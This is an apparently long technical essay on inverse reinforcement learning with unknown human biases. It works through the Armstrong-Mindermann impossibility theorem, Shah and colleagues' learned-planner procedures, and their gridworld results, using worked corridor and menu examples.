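Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2015 through a thought experiment called the easy goal inference problem. The observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open even with these advantages.

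The usual machine learning standard of preferring more accurate models does not help here. A perfectly accurate model of the person in the corridor also goes left from cell 2. To do better than the person, a machine needs a model of mistakes that counts this step as a mistake, and nothing in the table provides one. The third pair in the table has the same defect, because pursuing its reward reproduces the person's policy, including the errors.

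Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Christiano also thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question "what does this person want?" was never well defined than to make this approach work.

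### Assumption 1: the person plans in the same way across similar tasks

Shah and colleagues accept the theorem and look for the weakest assumptions that get around it. Assumption 1 is that the demonstrator uses the same planner in sufficiently similar environments, even if their rewards differ. This is meant to exclude a demonstrator who maximises reward in one maze and minimises it in a similar one.

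In the interview with Filan, Shah admits to having no formal definition of "the same" planner. A rule such as "if there is a ball on top of the vase, follow this policy, and otherwise follow that one" is technically a single planner, and so is any lookup table. Shah means that one reasonably simple planner covers all the tasks. Shah isn't embarrassed by this reliance on simplicity, because all learning from experience needs something like it. For example, no observation so far rules out an invisible evil god who will turn off the sun tomorrow.

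In practice, assumption 1 means using a single neural network for all tasks. Networks tend to learn simple functions, and Shah and colleagues strengthen this tendency with L2 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This discourages some degenerate pairs more than others.

A value iteration network's small capacity should exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner would have to store the person's moves on thousands of different grids in its weights, and the network has only a few small kernels. The limit is less useful for excluding a planner that looks only one step ahead, which is simpler than the true one. In that case the inferred rewards can store the behaviour instead, since the observer can choose a separate reward for every cell of every grid.

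The penalty cannot rule out the sign flip. If we reverse the sign of the first-layer weights that multiply the reward in a trained network, the altered network computes from −r exactly what the original computed from r, so it fits the behaviour equally well. Its penalty is also the same, because (−w)² = w². If training starts from random weights and rewards that are as likely to be positive as negative, it is equally likely to produce either network.

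Before running the experiments, Shah hoped the theorem would be like other "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method works on every conceivable problem but rarely matter in practice. With assumption 1 alone, however, the inferred rewards were useless, earning about zero on average. Shah still expects the impossibility to be a problem only in theory, but told Filan that some further assumption is necessary. This seems right to me, since the theorem rules out inference from behaviour alone, and an assumption that excludes the sign flip may be quite modest.

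Assumption 1 is also a strong claim about people. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, because they rely on rules of thumb specific to each domain. For example, someone might be overconfident when driving and overcautious when walking. An observer who treats these as similar tasks might learn a planner in which the two errors cancel out, and would then misinterpret the person's behaviour in both. Learning a separate planner for each task leaves less data for each, and the behaviour doesn't show which tasks should be grouped together.

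### Assumption 2a: the person is close to optimal

Shah and colleagues therefore add one of two further assumptions. Assumption 2a is that the demonstrator's planner is close to the optimal one. This excludes the sign flip, because someone who minimises their own reward is as far from optimal as possible. In practice, Shah and colleagues train the network to plan optimally before training it on the demonstrator's behaviour. To change from a maximiser into a minimiser in small steps, the network would probably have to pass through planners that respond to rewards wrongly or not at all, and those fit the behaviour badly.

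But assumption 2a doesn't exclude the reward that gives 1 for each move the person makes. Under that reward the person is perfectly optimal, so the observer would conclude that a smoker wants every cigarette. The corridor has the same problem even with rewards on cells. The twenty-step planner that values both ends almost equally is the wrong explanation, yet it is closer to optimal than the true planner. Assuming that the person is close to optimal can help the observer distinguish the reward from its negative, but an observer who gives that assumption too much weight will mistake every bias for a preference.

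"Close" therefore has to be quantified, and recent work on feasible reward sets offers a way to do this. These methods keep every reward consistent with the behaviour instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines an optimal demonstrator with weaker ones whose maximum shortfall the observer knows. If the optimal demonstrator chooses action A and a weaker one chooses B, then A is at least as good as B, and the known shortfall limits how much better it can be.

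Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, dropped the optimal demonstrator. They describe behaviour by d, the share of time (with later steps discounted) that the demonstrator spends on each combination of state and action. The average reward is then r·d, and a reward stays in the set if

max_d′ r·d′ − r·d ≤ ε

where d′ ranges over all possible behaviour and ε is the largest shortfall that the observer allows. Setting ε to zero gives back the assumption of optimality. With several demonstrators who share a reward function, the observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit.

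What an observer can conclude from the corridor depends heavily on ε. Suppose the two payments are scaled to add up to 1, and earnings are averaged over twenty steps from cell 2. By going left, the person earns 0.09 per step when they could have earned 0.77, a shortfall of about 0.69. If the observer sets ε to 0.7, they conclude that the right end is worth at most 11 times as much as the left, which is true but not very informative. Setting ε to 0.1 lowers that limit to 1.4 times, which is false. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on suboptimality may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

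They tested the method on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal behaviour fell short by an average of 0.389 under the inferred reward. With all twenty, the shortfall dropped to 0.043, while a standard method based on noisy rationality barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. The demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge, so each could correct for the others. If they had all been short-sighted in the same way, adding more of them would only have repeated the same constraint.

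A reward that is equal everywhere also satisfies every limit, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy they assume is much worse. This is another assumption about the demonstrators that can't be inferred from their behaviour alone.

### Assumption 2b: the reward is known for some tasks

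The alternative, assumption 2b, is that the observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks. The observer can then train the planner on those tasks and use it to infer the rewards in the others. This excludes the sign flip directly. If the observer knows that the right end of the corridor has a reward of 10 and the left end has a reward of 1, and sees the person go right from cell 3, the person isn't minimising reward.

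Assumption 2b still depends on assumption 1, because a planner could maximise rewards in every task where the observer knows them and minimise them everywhere else. But assumption 2b allows the person to be far from optimal, since even someone who reliably chose the worst action would reveal this in the tasks with known rewards.

Shah and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that we have strong expectations about what people want. When somebody walks into a glass door, onlookers conclude that the person didn't see it, not that they wanted to hit it. Armstrong and Mindermann think such judgements agree as often as they do because people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

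Knowing roughly what someone wants is easier than knowing the exact numbers that training requires. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, a method from experimental economics. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one, whereas doubling a sum of money doesn't generally double its value to someone. But the method works only for people who weigh probabilities correctly, and misjudging probabilities is one of the biases the planner is supposed to capture.

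The known tasks must also reveal the person's biases. Suppose every known task is a corridor of four cells with rewards of 1 and 10 at the ends. The person who looks three steps ahead can always see the larger reward and walks towards it, as an optimal planner would. An observer who learned the planner from these tasks could reasonably conclude that the person plans optimally. This observer would then misread the step left from cell 2 in the seven-cell corridor, just as the observer with the twenty-step model did.

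## Two procedures for fitting the planner and inferring the reward

The procedure for inferring rewards depends on whether some of the rewards are known or the demonstrator is assumed to be nearly optimal. Both procedures use the same network and measure of error, but they differ in what they fit first and what they hold fixed while fitting it.

Shah and colleagues write f_θ for the network, where θ stands for all of its weights. Given the world model w_i and reward function r_i of task i, the network outputs a probability for each action in each state. The cross-entropy loss compares these probabilities with the demonstrator's policy π_i and adds up the results over all tasks:

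L(θ, R) = − Σ_i Σ_s Σ_a π_i(a | s) log f_θ(a | s; w_i, r_i)

R is the list of reward functions, one for each task. If the demonstrator always moves right in some cell and the network gives that move a probability of 0.9, the cell adds 0.11 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 would add 0.69, and 0.1 would add 2.3. If the demonstrator sometimes moves right and sometimes up, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the demonstrator's. An observer who has only recorded trips, not the whole policy, can sum over the recorded actions instead.

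Gradient descent can lower this loss in three ways:

| Operation | Held fixed | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Train the planner | World models, behaviour, rewards R | Weights θ |
| Train the rewards | World models, behaviour, weights θ | Rewards R |
| Train both | World models, behaviour | Weights θ and rewards R |

### Running the planner backwards

Training the planner is ordinary imitation learning. Training the rewards is less familiar because it changes the network's input while keeping the weights fixed. Shah and colleagues compare it to feature visualisation, in which researchers freeze an image classifier and adjust an image's pixels until some part of the classifier responds strongly. In reward inference, the planner is the frozen network and the map of rewards is the input being adjusted.

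The observer starts with a guess at the rewards, and the network predicts a policy from it. Backpropagation carries the prediction errors back through the readout, the planning loop and the front layers to the input. The result is the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of each cell, and the observer moves each reward a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

r ← r − η ∂L/∂r

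Here η is the step size. The new rewards go back into the network, and the cycle repeats.

We can work through this by hand for the corridor with a reward at each end. Suppose the observer has a frozen planner that looks three steps ahead, as the person does, and turns its Q values into probabilities with a softmax. The observer knows that only the end cells have rewards, and initially guesses rewards of a = 1 at the left end and b = 1 at the right. From cell 2, going left is worth 2a and going right is worth 0, so the planner predicts a move to the left with probability 0.88. From cell 3, going left is worth a and going right is worth b, so the planner predicts each move with probability 0.5.

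The person actually goes left from cell 2 and right from cell 3. With a step size of 1, the error at cell 3 raises b by 0.5 and lowers a by 0.5. The error at cell 2 is 0.12, but a counts twice there, so the error raises a by 0.24. It doesn't change b, which is out of reach from cell 2. After one step, a is 0.74 and b is 1.5.

This search never finishes, because the person's choices never vary. The loss keeps falling as the rewards grow and the predictions get closer to certainty. The example is a logistic regression of the kind that Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. The rewards grow without limit, but their ratio settles at the value that makes the least certain prediction as certain as possible for rewards of a given overall size. In the corridor, b approaches three times a, although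 the true ratio is ten.

The two moves show only that a is positive and b is larger than a. The factor of three comes from gradient descent. It does no harm here, since a machine that planned twenty steps ahead with this ratio would make the same moves as one that used the true rewards. It could matter in a longer corridor, where the choice between a near reward and a far one depends on the exact ratio.

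The frozen planner is a trained network, so any error in its imitation of the demonstrator distorts the rewards inferred through it. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conjecture that the method's main limitation is that it first approximates the demonstrator and then solves a separate inverse problem through that approximation.

### The known-rewards procedure

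If the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks, the procedure takes two lines:

1. Train the planner on the tasks with known rewards.
2. Freeze the planner and train the rewards on the other tasks.

An example with a single choice shows what the first line contributes. A person chooses between A and B. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and let b now stand for a bias towards A that has nothing to do with how much the person wants it. The person chooses A with probability

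P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

In the known task, the two options have equal rewards, so d = 0, but the person chooses A 73 percent of the time. Training the planner sets b to 1, because 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. In a new task with unknown rewards, the person chooses A half the time, which requires d + b = 0. With b frozen at 1, training the rewards gives d = −1. The person prefers B, but their bias towards A offsets that preference. An observer who assumed the person was unbiased would infer d = 0 and conclude that the person had no preference.

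Without the known task, the observer has one equation and two unknowns. A bias of 1 with a reward difference of −1 fits perfectly, and so do 0 with 0, −5 with 5, and every other pair that adds up to zero. This is the simplest form of the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Any error in the first line also carries into the second. If the person happened to choose A in only 65 percent of the known cases, the observer would set b to 0.62 and infer a reward difference of −0.62 in the new task. The inference is also wrong if the bias differs between tasks. If the person leans towards A only in the known task, they really are indifferent in the new one, and the observer would wrongly infer that they prefer B.

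Freezing the planner prevents the new tasks from changing the estimate of the bias. This is a safeguard when the rewards inferred for those tasks are flexible enough to explain any behaviour, but it also discards any information the new behaviour might contain about how the person plans.

### The joint procedure

When the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, the procedure has six lines:

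1. Generate random world models and reward functions.
2. Compute how an optimal agent would behave in each.
3. Train the planner to imitate these optimal agents.
4. Freeze the planner and train the rewards on the demonstrator's behaviour.
5. Unfreeze the planner and train it and the rewards together on the same behaviour, starting from the results of lines 3 and 4.
6. Return the rewards.

The first three lines use no data from the demonstrator, so the observer can simulate as many optimal agents as they like. Line 4 then infers rewards as if the demonstrator were optimal, and line 5 lets the planner change to fit the behaviour better. The procedure doesn't return the final planner, although one could inspect it for signs of the demonstrator's biases.

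In the example with A and B, this procedure gives the wrong answer. Line 3 produces an unbiased planner, with b = 0. We assume this planner is noisy, because a strictly optimal one would always take the better option. The person chooses A half the time, so line 4 infers d = 0. This fits the behaviour exactly, so line 5 has no error to correct. The procedure returns d = 0, as the unbiased model did, but the true value is −1.

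**Line 5 can correct a bias only if it shows up in behaviour that no reward could explain under the planner from line 3.** Suppose the bias favours whichever option comes first on a menu. The person still prefers B by 1, and the pull of the first position is also 1. When A comes first, the two cancel and the person chooses B half the time. When B comes first, they add up and the person chooses B 88 percent of the time. An unbiased planner chooses B equally often in both cases, so no reward difference can fit both menus. Line 4 settles at d = −0.80, which predicts B 69 percent of the time. On both menus, the person chooses the first option more often than this predicts, so line 5 raises b, and with enough training it reaches the true values, b = 1 and d = −1.

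A gridworld provides more evidence of this kind than a single menu, because one reward function has to explain the demonstrator's moves from every open cell. But some biases look like preferences everywhere, as short-sightedness does in the corridor, and line 5 would be unlikely to correct them.

Stopping after line 4 is equivalent to assuming the demonstrator is optimal. Shah and colleagues can therefore measure what joint training adds by comparing the full procedure with that assumption. In their simulations, the full procedure recovered better rewards on average.

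They also tried replacing line 5 with what they call coordinate ascent, which trains the planner with the rewards fixed, then the rewards with the planner fixed, and repeats. In the menu example, training b with d held at −0.80 gives b = 0.93, and training d again gives −0.97. Further rounds approach the true values.

When many pairs fit equally well, the order of training can determine which one is learned. In the earlier example of a single choice between A and B, suppose training starts from b = 3 and d = 0 instead of from an unbiased planner. If alternation begins with the rewards, it keeps b at 3 and sets d to −3. If it begins with the planner, it sets b to 0 and leaves d at 0. Joint training changes both by the same amount and stops at b = 1.5 and d = −1.5. All three pairs fit the behaviour equally well. In the gridworlds, joint training did slightly better than alternation on average.

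### Why a starting point and not a penalty?

The loss that line 5 minimises does not favour a near-optimal planner. The assumption of near-optimality enters only through the starting weights. Shah and colleagues describe this as a form of regularisation, but the only explicit penalty in their experiments is an L2 penalty on the network's weights, with a scale of 0.0001, which pulls them towards zero. A network with all-zero weights would ignore the reward and give every action the same probability, so the penalty pulls the planner weakly away from optimality.

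In the interview, Filan called initialisation a strange way to use the assumption, and would have expected a prior or an L2 penalty for moving away from the optimal planner's weights. With initialisation, the strength of the assumption depends on how long training runs and how large its steps are. Shah replied that initialisation was the first approach that came to mind and seemed to work reasonably well. Shah did not recall considering a penalty, but agreed that it would be easier to control and seemed better.

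The menu example shows how much the training settings can matter. Each row below starts from the result of line 4, with b = 0 and d = −0.80:

| Training in line 5 | Bias b | Reward difference d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of size 0.1 | 0.32 | −0.80 |
| 100 steps of size 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| 10 steps of size 1 | 0.96 | −0.97 |
| Penalty of b²/2, trained until nothing changes | 0.27 | −0.82 |
| No penalty, trained until nothing changes | 1 | −1 |

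After ten small steps the planner is still mostly unbiased, and after a hundred the assumption has almost no influence. Ten large steps move the planner about as far as a hundred small ones. With the penalty, the result no longer depends on when training stops, and the observer has to choose the penalty's strength explicitly.

Early stopping and a penalty are closely related, as the table suggests. Wu and colleagues compare t steps of size η with an L2 penalty of strength 1/(ηt), for smooth convex losses and training that starts from zero. The two resulting sets of weights always point within 45 degrees of each other, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. By this rule, ten steps of size 0.1 correspond to a penalty of strength 1, the one in the table, and the two estimates of b are similar. The rule is only approximate, since a hundred such steps give b = 0.95, while the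 corresponding penalty of strength 0.1 would give 0.76.

For linear regression, *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) uses an older result to show that a fixed number of gradient steps yields exactly the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point. The width of the prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the data.

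Shah and Filan briefly discussed this connection in the interview. Shah was wary of a Bayesian treatment because someone would have to design the hypothesis space, and Filan pointed out that regularisation is implicitly Bayesian anyway. Shah then guessed that the same might be true of initialisation, given the other training settings. This is correct for linear regression. A value iteration network is not linear, and its joint loss is not convex, so an observer cannot use either result to work out how strong a prior the training settings amount to. For nonlinear models, Grant and colleagues claim only that early stopping acts as an implicit prior.

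The penalty that Filan proposed already had a name in image recognition. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call it L2-SP, for "starting point". Written for a planner, it would add this to the loss:

(α/2) ‖θ − θ_opt‖²

Here θ_opt are the weights after line 3, and α sets how strongly the penalty keeps the planner's weights close to θ_opt. Li and colleagues found that this penalty worked better than the ordinary one when they adapted image classifiers to new tasks. They argue that the ordinary penalty makes a network more likely to lose what it learned before.

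They also started training from the old weights, which seems to have been important. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier group used the same penalty with random starting weights and concluded that the result behaved much like learning from scratch. A random start would be even riskier in a planner, since training could settle on a network that minimises reward. It would therefore be sensible to use the optimal planner as both the starting point and the reference for the penalty.

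Both methods measure closeness between weights, which is a poor substitute for closeness between plans because a small change to an important weight can alter the planner's moves across the whole map, and a large change to an unimportant one may alter none. The sign flip in the network's first layer that produces a minimiser, the worst possible planner, moves the weights by only twice the length of the reversed weights. An ordinary L2 penalty shrinks those weights, which brings the minimiser closer. The suboptimality limit of Kim and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures lost reward instead.

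An explicit penalty would also leave open how to choose α. Choosing the value that best predicts new data, as machine-learning researchers usually do, is unsafe here. When Shah and colleagues left out lines 1 to 4, the jointly trained network predicted the demonstrators' moves on rearranged grids better than any of their other methods, but the rewards it inferred were useless.

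## Learned planners against correct and wrong assumptions in simulation

Learning the planner is worthwhile only if it recovers better rewards than assuming one. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators so they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones. They hypothesized that a method that allows for an unknown bias should do better than one that assumes a particular wrong planner. In the interview with Filan, Shah credits the style of the experiment to a co-author, Anca Dragan, who prefers experiments like those in the ordinary sciences to the usual machine-learning competition for higher scores.

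### Twelve demonstrators and four methods

The worlds were random 14×14 grids, each with seven squares that had a positive or negative reward. Shah and colleagues kept at least half of each grid free of walls and made sure the demonstrator could reach all seven squares from the start. Schwarzer and colleagues, who later reran the benchmark with as much of the original code as they could, list the other settings. The demonstrator started in the centre, and its moves slipped 20 percent of the time. Each move carried a penalty of 0.01, staying still carried none, and the discount factor was 0.95. A demonstrator that reached a square with a positive reward could stay there and collect the reward at every step.

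The twelve demonstrators were an optimal one and the five biased ones (naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident and underconfident), each with and without noise. A noise-free demonstrator calculates Q values, possibly with a bias, and takes the action with the highest value, choosing among the best actions if there is a tie. A noisy one applies the Boltzmann-rational formula to the same Q values.

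This noise can be large. For example, suppose an unbiased but noisy demonstrator is five steps in a straight line from a square worth 1, with no walls or other rewards nearby. Ignoring slips, stepping towards the square has a Q value of 15.5, staying put has 14.7, and each of the other three moves has 14.0. The demonstrator therefore steps towards the reward only 47 percent of the time, stays put 22 percent of the time, and makes each of the other moves about 10 percent of the time.

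Shah and colleagues compared four methods, all of which used a VIN with ten repetitions and searched for rewards by gradient descent. Two methods assumed a planner by training the network on simulated agents, optimal in one method and Boltzmann-rational in the other, and then freezing it. The other two were the known-rewards procedure and the joint procedure.

Shah told Filan that an observer who assumed a Boltzmann-rational planner would do better without a network. But comparing a learned network with an exact algorithm would mix the benefit of learning with the harm from the network's approximation errors. All four methods share the network, so those errors affect all of them, and the comparison isolates the effect of learning.

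### What percent reward measures

Shah and colleagues score an inferred reward function by planning optimally with it, then dividing the true reward the plan earns by the most that any plan could have earned. They call the result percent reward. Shah explained to Filan that the learned planner plays no part in this step, so the score measures only the inferred reward.

Shah also told Filan that the score depends mostly on whether the inferred reward identifies the best square in the grid. Suppose the best square is worth 1 and lies eight steps from the start, and a square worth 0.5 lies halfway along the route. If we ignore slips and the cost of moving, walking to the best square and staying there earns 13.3, and crossing the smaller reward's square on the way adds 0.4. If the inferred reward function identifies the best square but omits the other six rewards, the score is still about 97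 percent, whether the function assigns the best square a value of 1 or 100. If the function instead leads the machine to a different square worth 0.7, also eight steps away, the score drops to 68 percent.

The relative sizes of the rewards matter more when a smaller one is much closer. A square worth 0.7 right beside the start would also earn the agent 13.3, so a small error in either value could change the plan, though the wrong choice would then lose very little reward.

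The score also depends on where the machine starts. In the corridor with a reward at each end, the observer who assumed twenty-step planning concluded that the two ends were worth almost the same. A machine that plans with those rewards goes left from cell 2 and earns 19 of a possible 170 (11 percent). From cell 3, it goes right and scores 100 percent with the same badly wrong reward function. Each grid has a single start, so only the average over many grids is informative.

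A test of whether the inferred reward parameters are correct would be much harder to pass. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a result from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in tasks with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model of the demonstrator can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward parameters. Such errors affect percent reward only if they change the machine's behavior.

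### The results

Here are the averages over all twelve demonstrators, followed by nine of the individual results, in percent reward:

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Known-rewards procedure | Joint procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
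| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |

Each number is an average over ten runs with different random seeds. Shah and colleagues' error margins are mostly between 1 and 3 points and appear to be standard errors, so differences of a point or two mean little.

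On average, both learning methods did better than both assumptions, as the hypothesis predicted. But the average depends heavily on the mix of demonstrators. Half of them were noisy, and assuming optimality did much worse with those than with the others. With only the six noise-free demonstrators, assuming optimality would have averaged 86.6, the same as the known-rewards procedure and within half a point of the joint procedure.

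### When the assumption is correct

When the demonstrator is optimal, correctly assuming an optimal planner scores 87.3, and learning the planner from known rewards scores 86.9. When the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the scores are 90.7 and 91.4. Learning the planner from known rewards seems to work about as well as assuming the correct one, as the experiment's design almost guarantees. In the optimal case, both methods train the same network on optimal behaviour with known rewards, and differ only in whether that behaviour is called simulation or demonstration. The small gaps mainly show how much results vary from run to run.

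The joint procedure tests whether a planner can be learned without any of the demonstrator's rewards. It scores 88.5 on the optimal demonstrator, so joint training did not hurt performance when the initial assumption of optimality was correct. The procedure starts with an optimal planner, so on the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator it would score 8.5 without joint training, the same as assuming optimality. Joint training raises that score to 91.3, so the network had learned from behaviour alone that this demonstrator was noisy.

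### When the assumption is wrong

The loss from wrong assumptions about the demonstrator ranges from none to almost all of the reward. Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal leaves 8.5 percent of the reward when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and 7.0 percent when it is noisy and overconfident.

The optimal agents in the training data split their choices only between actions that tie for best. To reproduce a demonstrator who steps towards a square 47 percent of the time and stays put 22 percent of the time, the search therefore has to find rewards that make all the actions almost equally good. Such rewards differ little between squares, so small errors can determine which square has the highest reward. This may explain the very low scores.

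Shah and colleagues write that assuming optimality does not do well when the demonstrator has any noise. This is too strong, because the noisy underconfident demonstrator still gave 86.7, an exception they don't discuss. The same pattern appears when an exact planner replaces the network, so the network's errors are not the cause.

The opposite mistake, assuming noise where there is none, does less harm and its effect varies less, with scores between 70.7 and 77.1 for all six noise-free demonstrators. In theory it could have been harmless for some of them. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise a theorem of Skalse and Abate, which says that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality finds the right optimal policies in the limit only for demonstrators who take optimal actions most often. An optimal demonstrator meets this condition, yet the score was 73.9. The search for rewards may explain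 the shortfall. With a perfectly reliable demonstrator, the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow, as it did in the corridor, so the inferred map depends on when training stops.

Assuming optimality beat assuming Boltzmann rationality in every noise-free row and did worse in every noisy row. The observer in these experiments sees the demonstrator's whole policy, including the probability of each action in each cell, so it can easily tell whether the demonstrator is noisy. If it had used this to pick the better of the two standard assumptions, it would have averaged 85.7 without learning anything about biases. The joint procedure beats that average by 0.7 points, and the known-rewards procedure beats it by 3.8. Both margins are much smaller than those over either assumption alone.

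### Which biases did the network learn?

Almost all of that 3.8-point lead comes from two demonstrators, the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. The known-rewards procedure scored 98.5 and 98.8 on them, more than 20 points above the better assumption. On the other ten demonstrators, its gains and losses cancel out.

The two scores are also higher than any other score the four methods achieved, including those for demonstrators with no bias. Noise probably helped, because a noise-free demonstrator shows which action has the highest Q value but not by how much. Five steps from a reward, the noisy demonstrator steps towards it 47 percent of the time and stays put 22 percent of the time. An observer who knows how the noise works can take the logarithm of the ratio and find that the two Q values differ by about 0.8. The observer here sees exact probabilities. Estimating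 them usably from recorded trips would require the demonstrator to pass through the same cell many times.

Chan and colleagues found that a biased demonstrator can be more informative than a rational one if the observer has the right model, and the hyperbolic discounters may be an example. The network almost certainly did not have exactly the right model, since a VIN can only approximate hyperbolic discounting, but it only had to imitate the discounters closely enough to find the best square.

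The joint procedure scored 75.8 and 77.0 on these two demonstrators, about as well as the Boltzmann assumption. We would expect this if joint training had learned their noise but not their discounting. The other rows fit this explanation. Compared with the optimal starting planner alone, joint training raised the result by 82.8 points for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and 79.3 for the noisy overconfident one, but by an average of 0.2 for the five demonstrators with a systematic bias and no noise. The experiment gives good evidence that the joint procedure can learn how noisy someone is, but hardly any that it can learn a systematic bias.

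Learning most of these biases offered little benefit, because assuming an optimal demonstrator already worked about as well for most biased demonstrators as for the optimal one. That assumption scored 87.3 when the demonstrator was optimal, 87.5 when it was overconfident and 88.0 when it was underconfident. It also did little or no harm with the two noise-free hyperbolic discounters. The score fell noticeably only for the myopic demonstrator, to 82.8.

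Shah and colleagues suggest that if a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes optimality can work out where that square is, and a machine that goes there and stays will do nearly as well as possible. An underconfident demonstrator may take a very long detour around a patch of penalties but still end up where an optimal one would. Misreading the detour lowers percent reward only if it leads the machine somewhere else. A task in which the route mattered more than the destination would have been a tougher test of the optimality assumption, and perhaps a better one for the learned planners.

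With known rewards, learning the network did worse than making a wrong assumption about the demonstrator in both overconfident cases. The network scored 82.1 on the noise-free demonstrator, compared with 87.5 for assuming optimality, and 79.2 on the noisy one, compared with 84.1 for assuming Boltzmann rationality. The first gap is about three standard errors and is probably real, while the second could be due to chance. The result is odd because overconfidence is one of the biases that a VIN's kernels can represent most directly.

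The joint procedure, which was given none of the rewards, did better than the known-rewards procedure in both cases. Shah had expected known rewards to help a great deal, since they provide a direct way to learn the biases, and told Filan he was surprised that their advantage was so small. Without the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, the advantage disappears, and the joint procedure leads by 88.4 to 87.7. Shah and colleagues think this is because the joint procedure starts from an optimal planner and most of the demonstrators were close to optimal. An observer with known rewards could also train the network on simulated optimal agents before showing it the demonstrator's behaviour, but none of the variants they report combines known rewards with this initial training.

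### Leaving out the optimal start

Nearly all of the joint procedure's performance came from its initialisation. When Shah and colleagues removed the first four lines, so that the planner and the rewards both started from random values, percent reward dropped from 86.4 to 2.6. When they alternated between training the planner and training the rewards, it dropped from 85.0 to −3.9. The rewards in the grids are roughly symmetric around zero, so, as Shah told Filan, optimising a random reward function should earn about nothing on average.

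The order of training mattered far less. With the optimal start, training the planner and the rewards together did better than alternating between them for ten of the twelve demonstrators, usually by two to five points. Alternating did better for the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated discounters, scoring 82.5 and 80.1, against 75.8 and 77.0 for joint training. The first gap is nearly seven points, but it isn't conclusive with margins of 2.4 and 2.9.

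In the runs that collapsed, the inferred rewards were mostly unrelated to the true ones, which matches Shah's description of them to Filan as "pretty arbitrary". Sign flips would also give an average of about zero if a random start were equally likely to produce a maximiser or a minimiser. But all the tasks in a run share one network, so a minimiser would reverse every inferred reward in that run. Some runs would score around 85 and others around −85, and the standard error over ten runs would be close to 30. The margins are 3.7 for joint training and between 1.1 and 4.5 for alternation, so the individual runs must have scored near zero too.

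The appendix gives the same score and margin, 2.6 ± 3.7, for all twelve demonstrators, which is strange because separate training runs on different behaviour shouldn't agree exactly. This could happen if every demonstrator's runs used the same ten seeds and the random starting values still dominated the inferred maps after training, or it could be a copying error. Shah and colleagues don't comment on it, so it is safest to count the twelve entries as a single measurement. The results for alternation do vary between demonstrators, from −0.8 to −8.7, and they support the same conclusion about the starting point.

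### The best predictions came with useless rewards

Shah and colleagues also checked how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves on new grids. These had the same rewards as before but different walls, and the prediction used the inferred reward and the method's own planner. The table gives the percentage of moves predicted and the percent reward for two of the demonstrators:

| Method | Optimal: moves predicted | Optimal: percent reward | Noisy naive: moves predicted | Noisy naive: percent reward |
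|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal | 61.3 | 87.3 | 56.6 | 52.8 |
| Assume Boltzmann | 59.8 | 73.9 | 59.8 | 77.3 |
| Known-rewards procedure | 62.0 | 86.9 | 60.4 | 98.5 |
| Joint procedure | 63.6 | 88.5 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Joint procedure without the optimal start | 72.4 | 2.6 | 68.5 | 2.6 |

The version that started from random values made the best predictions for all twelve demonstrators, beating the full joint procedure by 5 to 9 points. Choosing a method in the usual way, by testing predictions on new data, would therefore have selected this version every time, even though the rewards it inferred were worthless.

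All the accuracies look low, partly because a demonstrator often has several equally good moves. In a grid where moves always succeed, someone heading for a square three cells to the right and four cells up can start in either direction. If they choose at random, even a perfect model will predict that first move correctly only half the time. On an open 14×14 grid with a single goal, 169 of the other 195 cells offer two equally good moves, so a perfect model would average 57 percent. Walls and slips break many of these ties, and the actual limit must be higher, since one method reached 72.8 percent for the overconfident demonstrator. But ties affect every method alike, so they can't explain why the random start predicted best.

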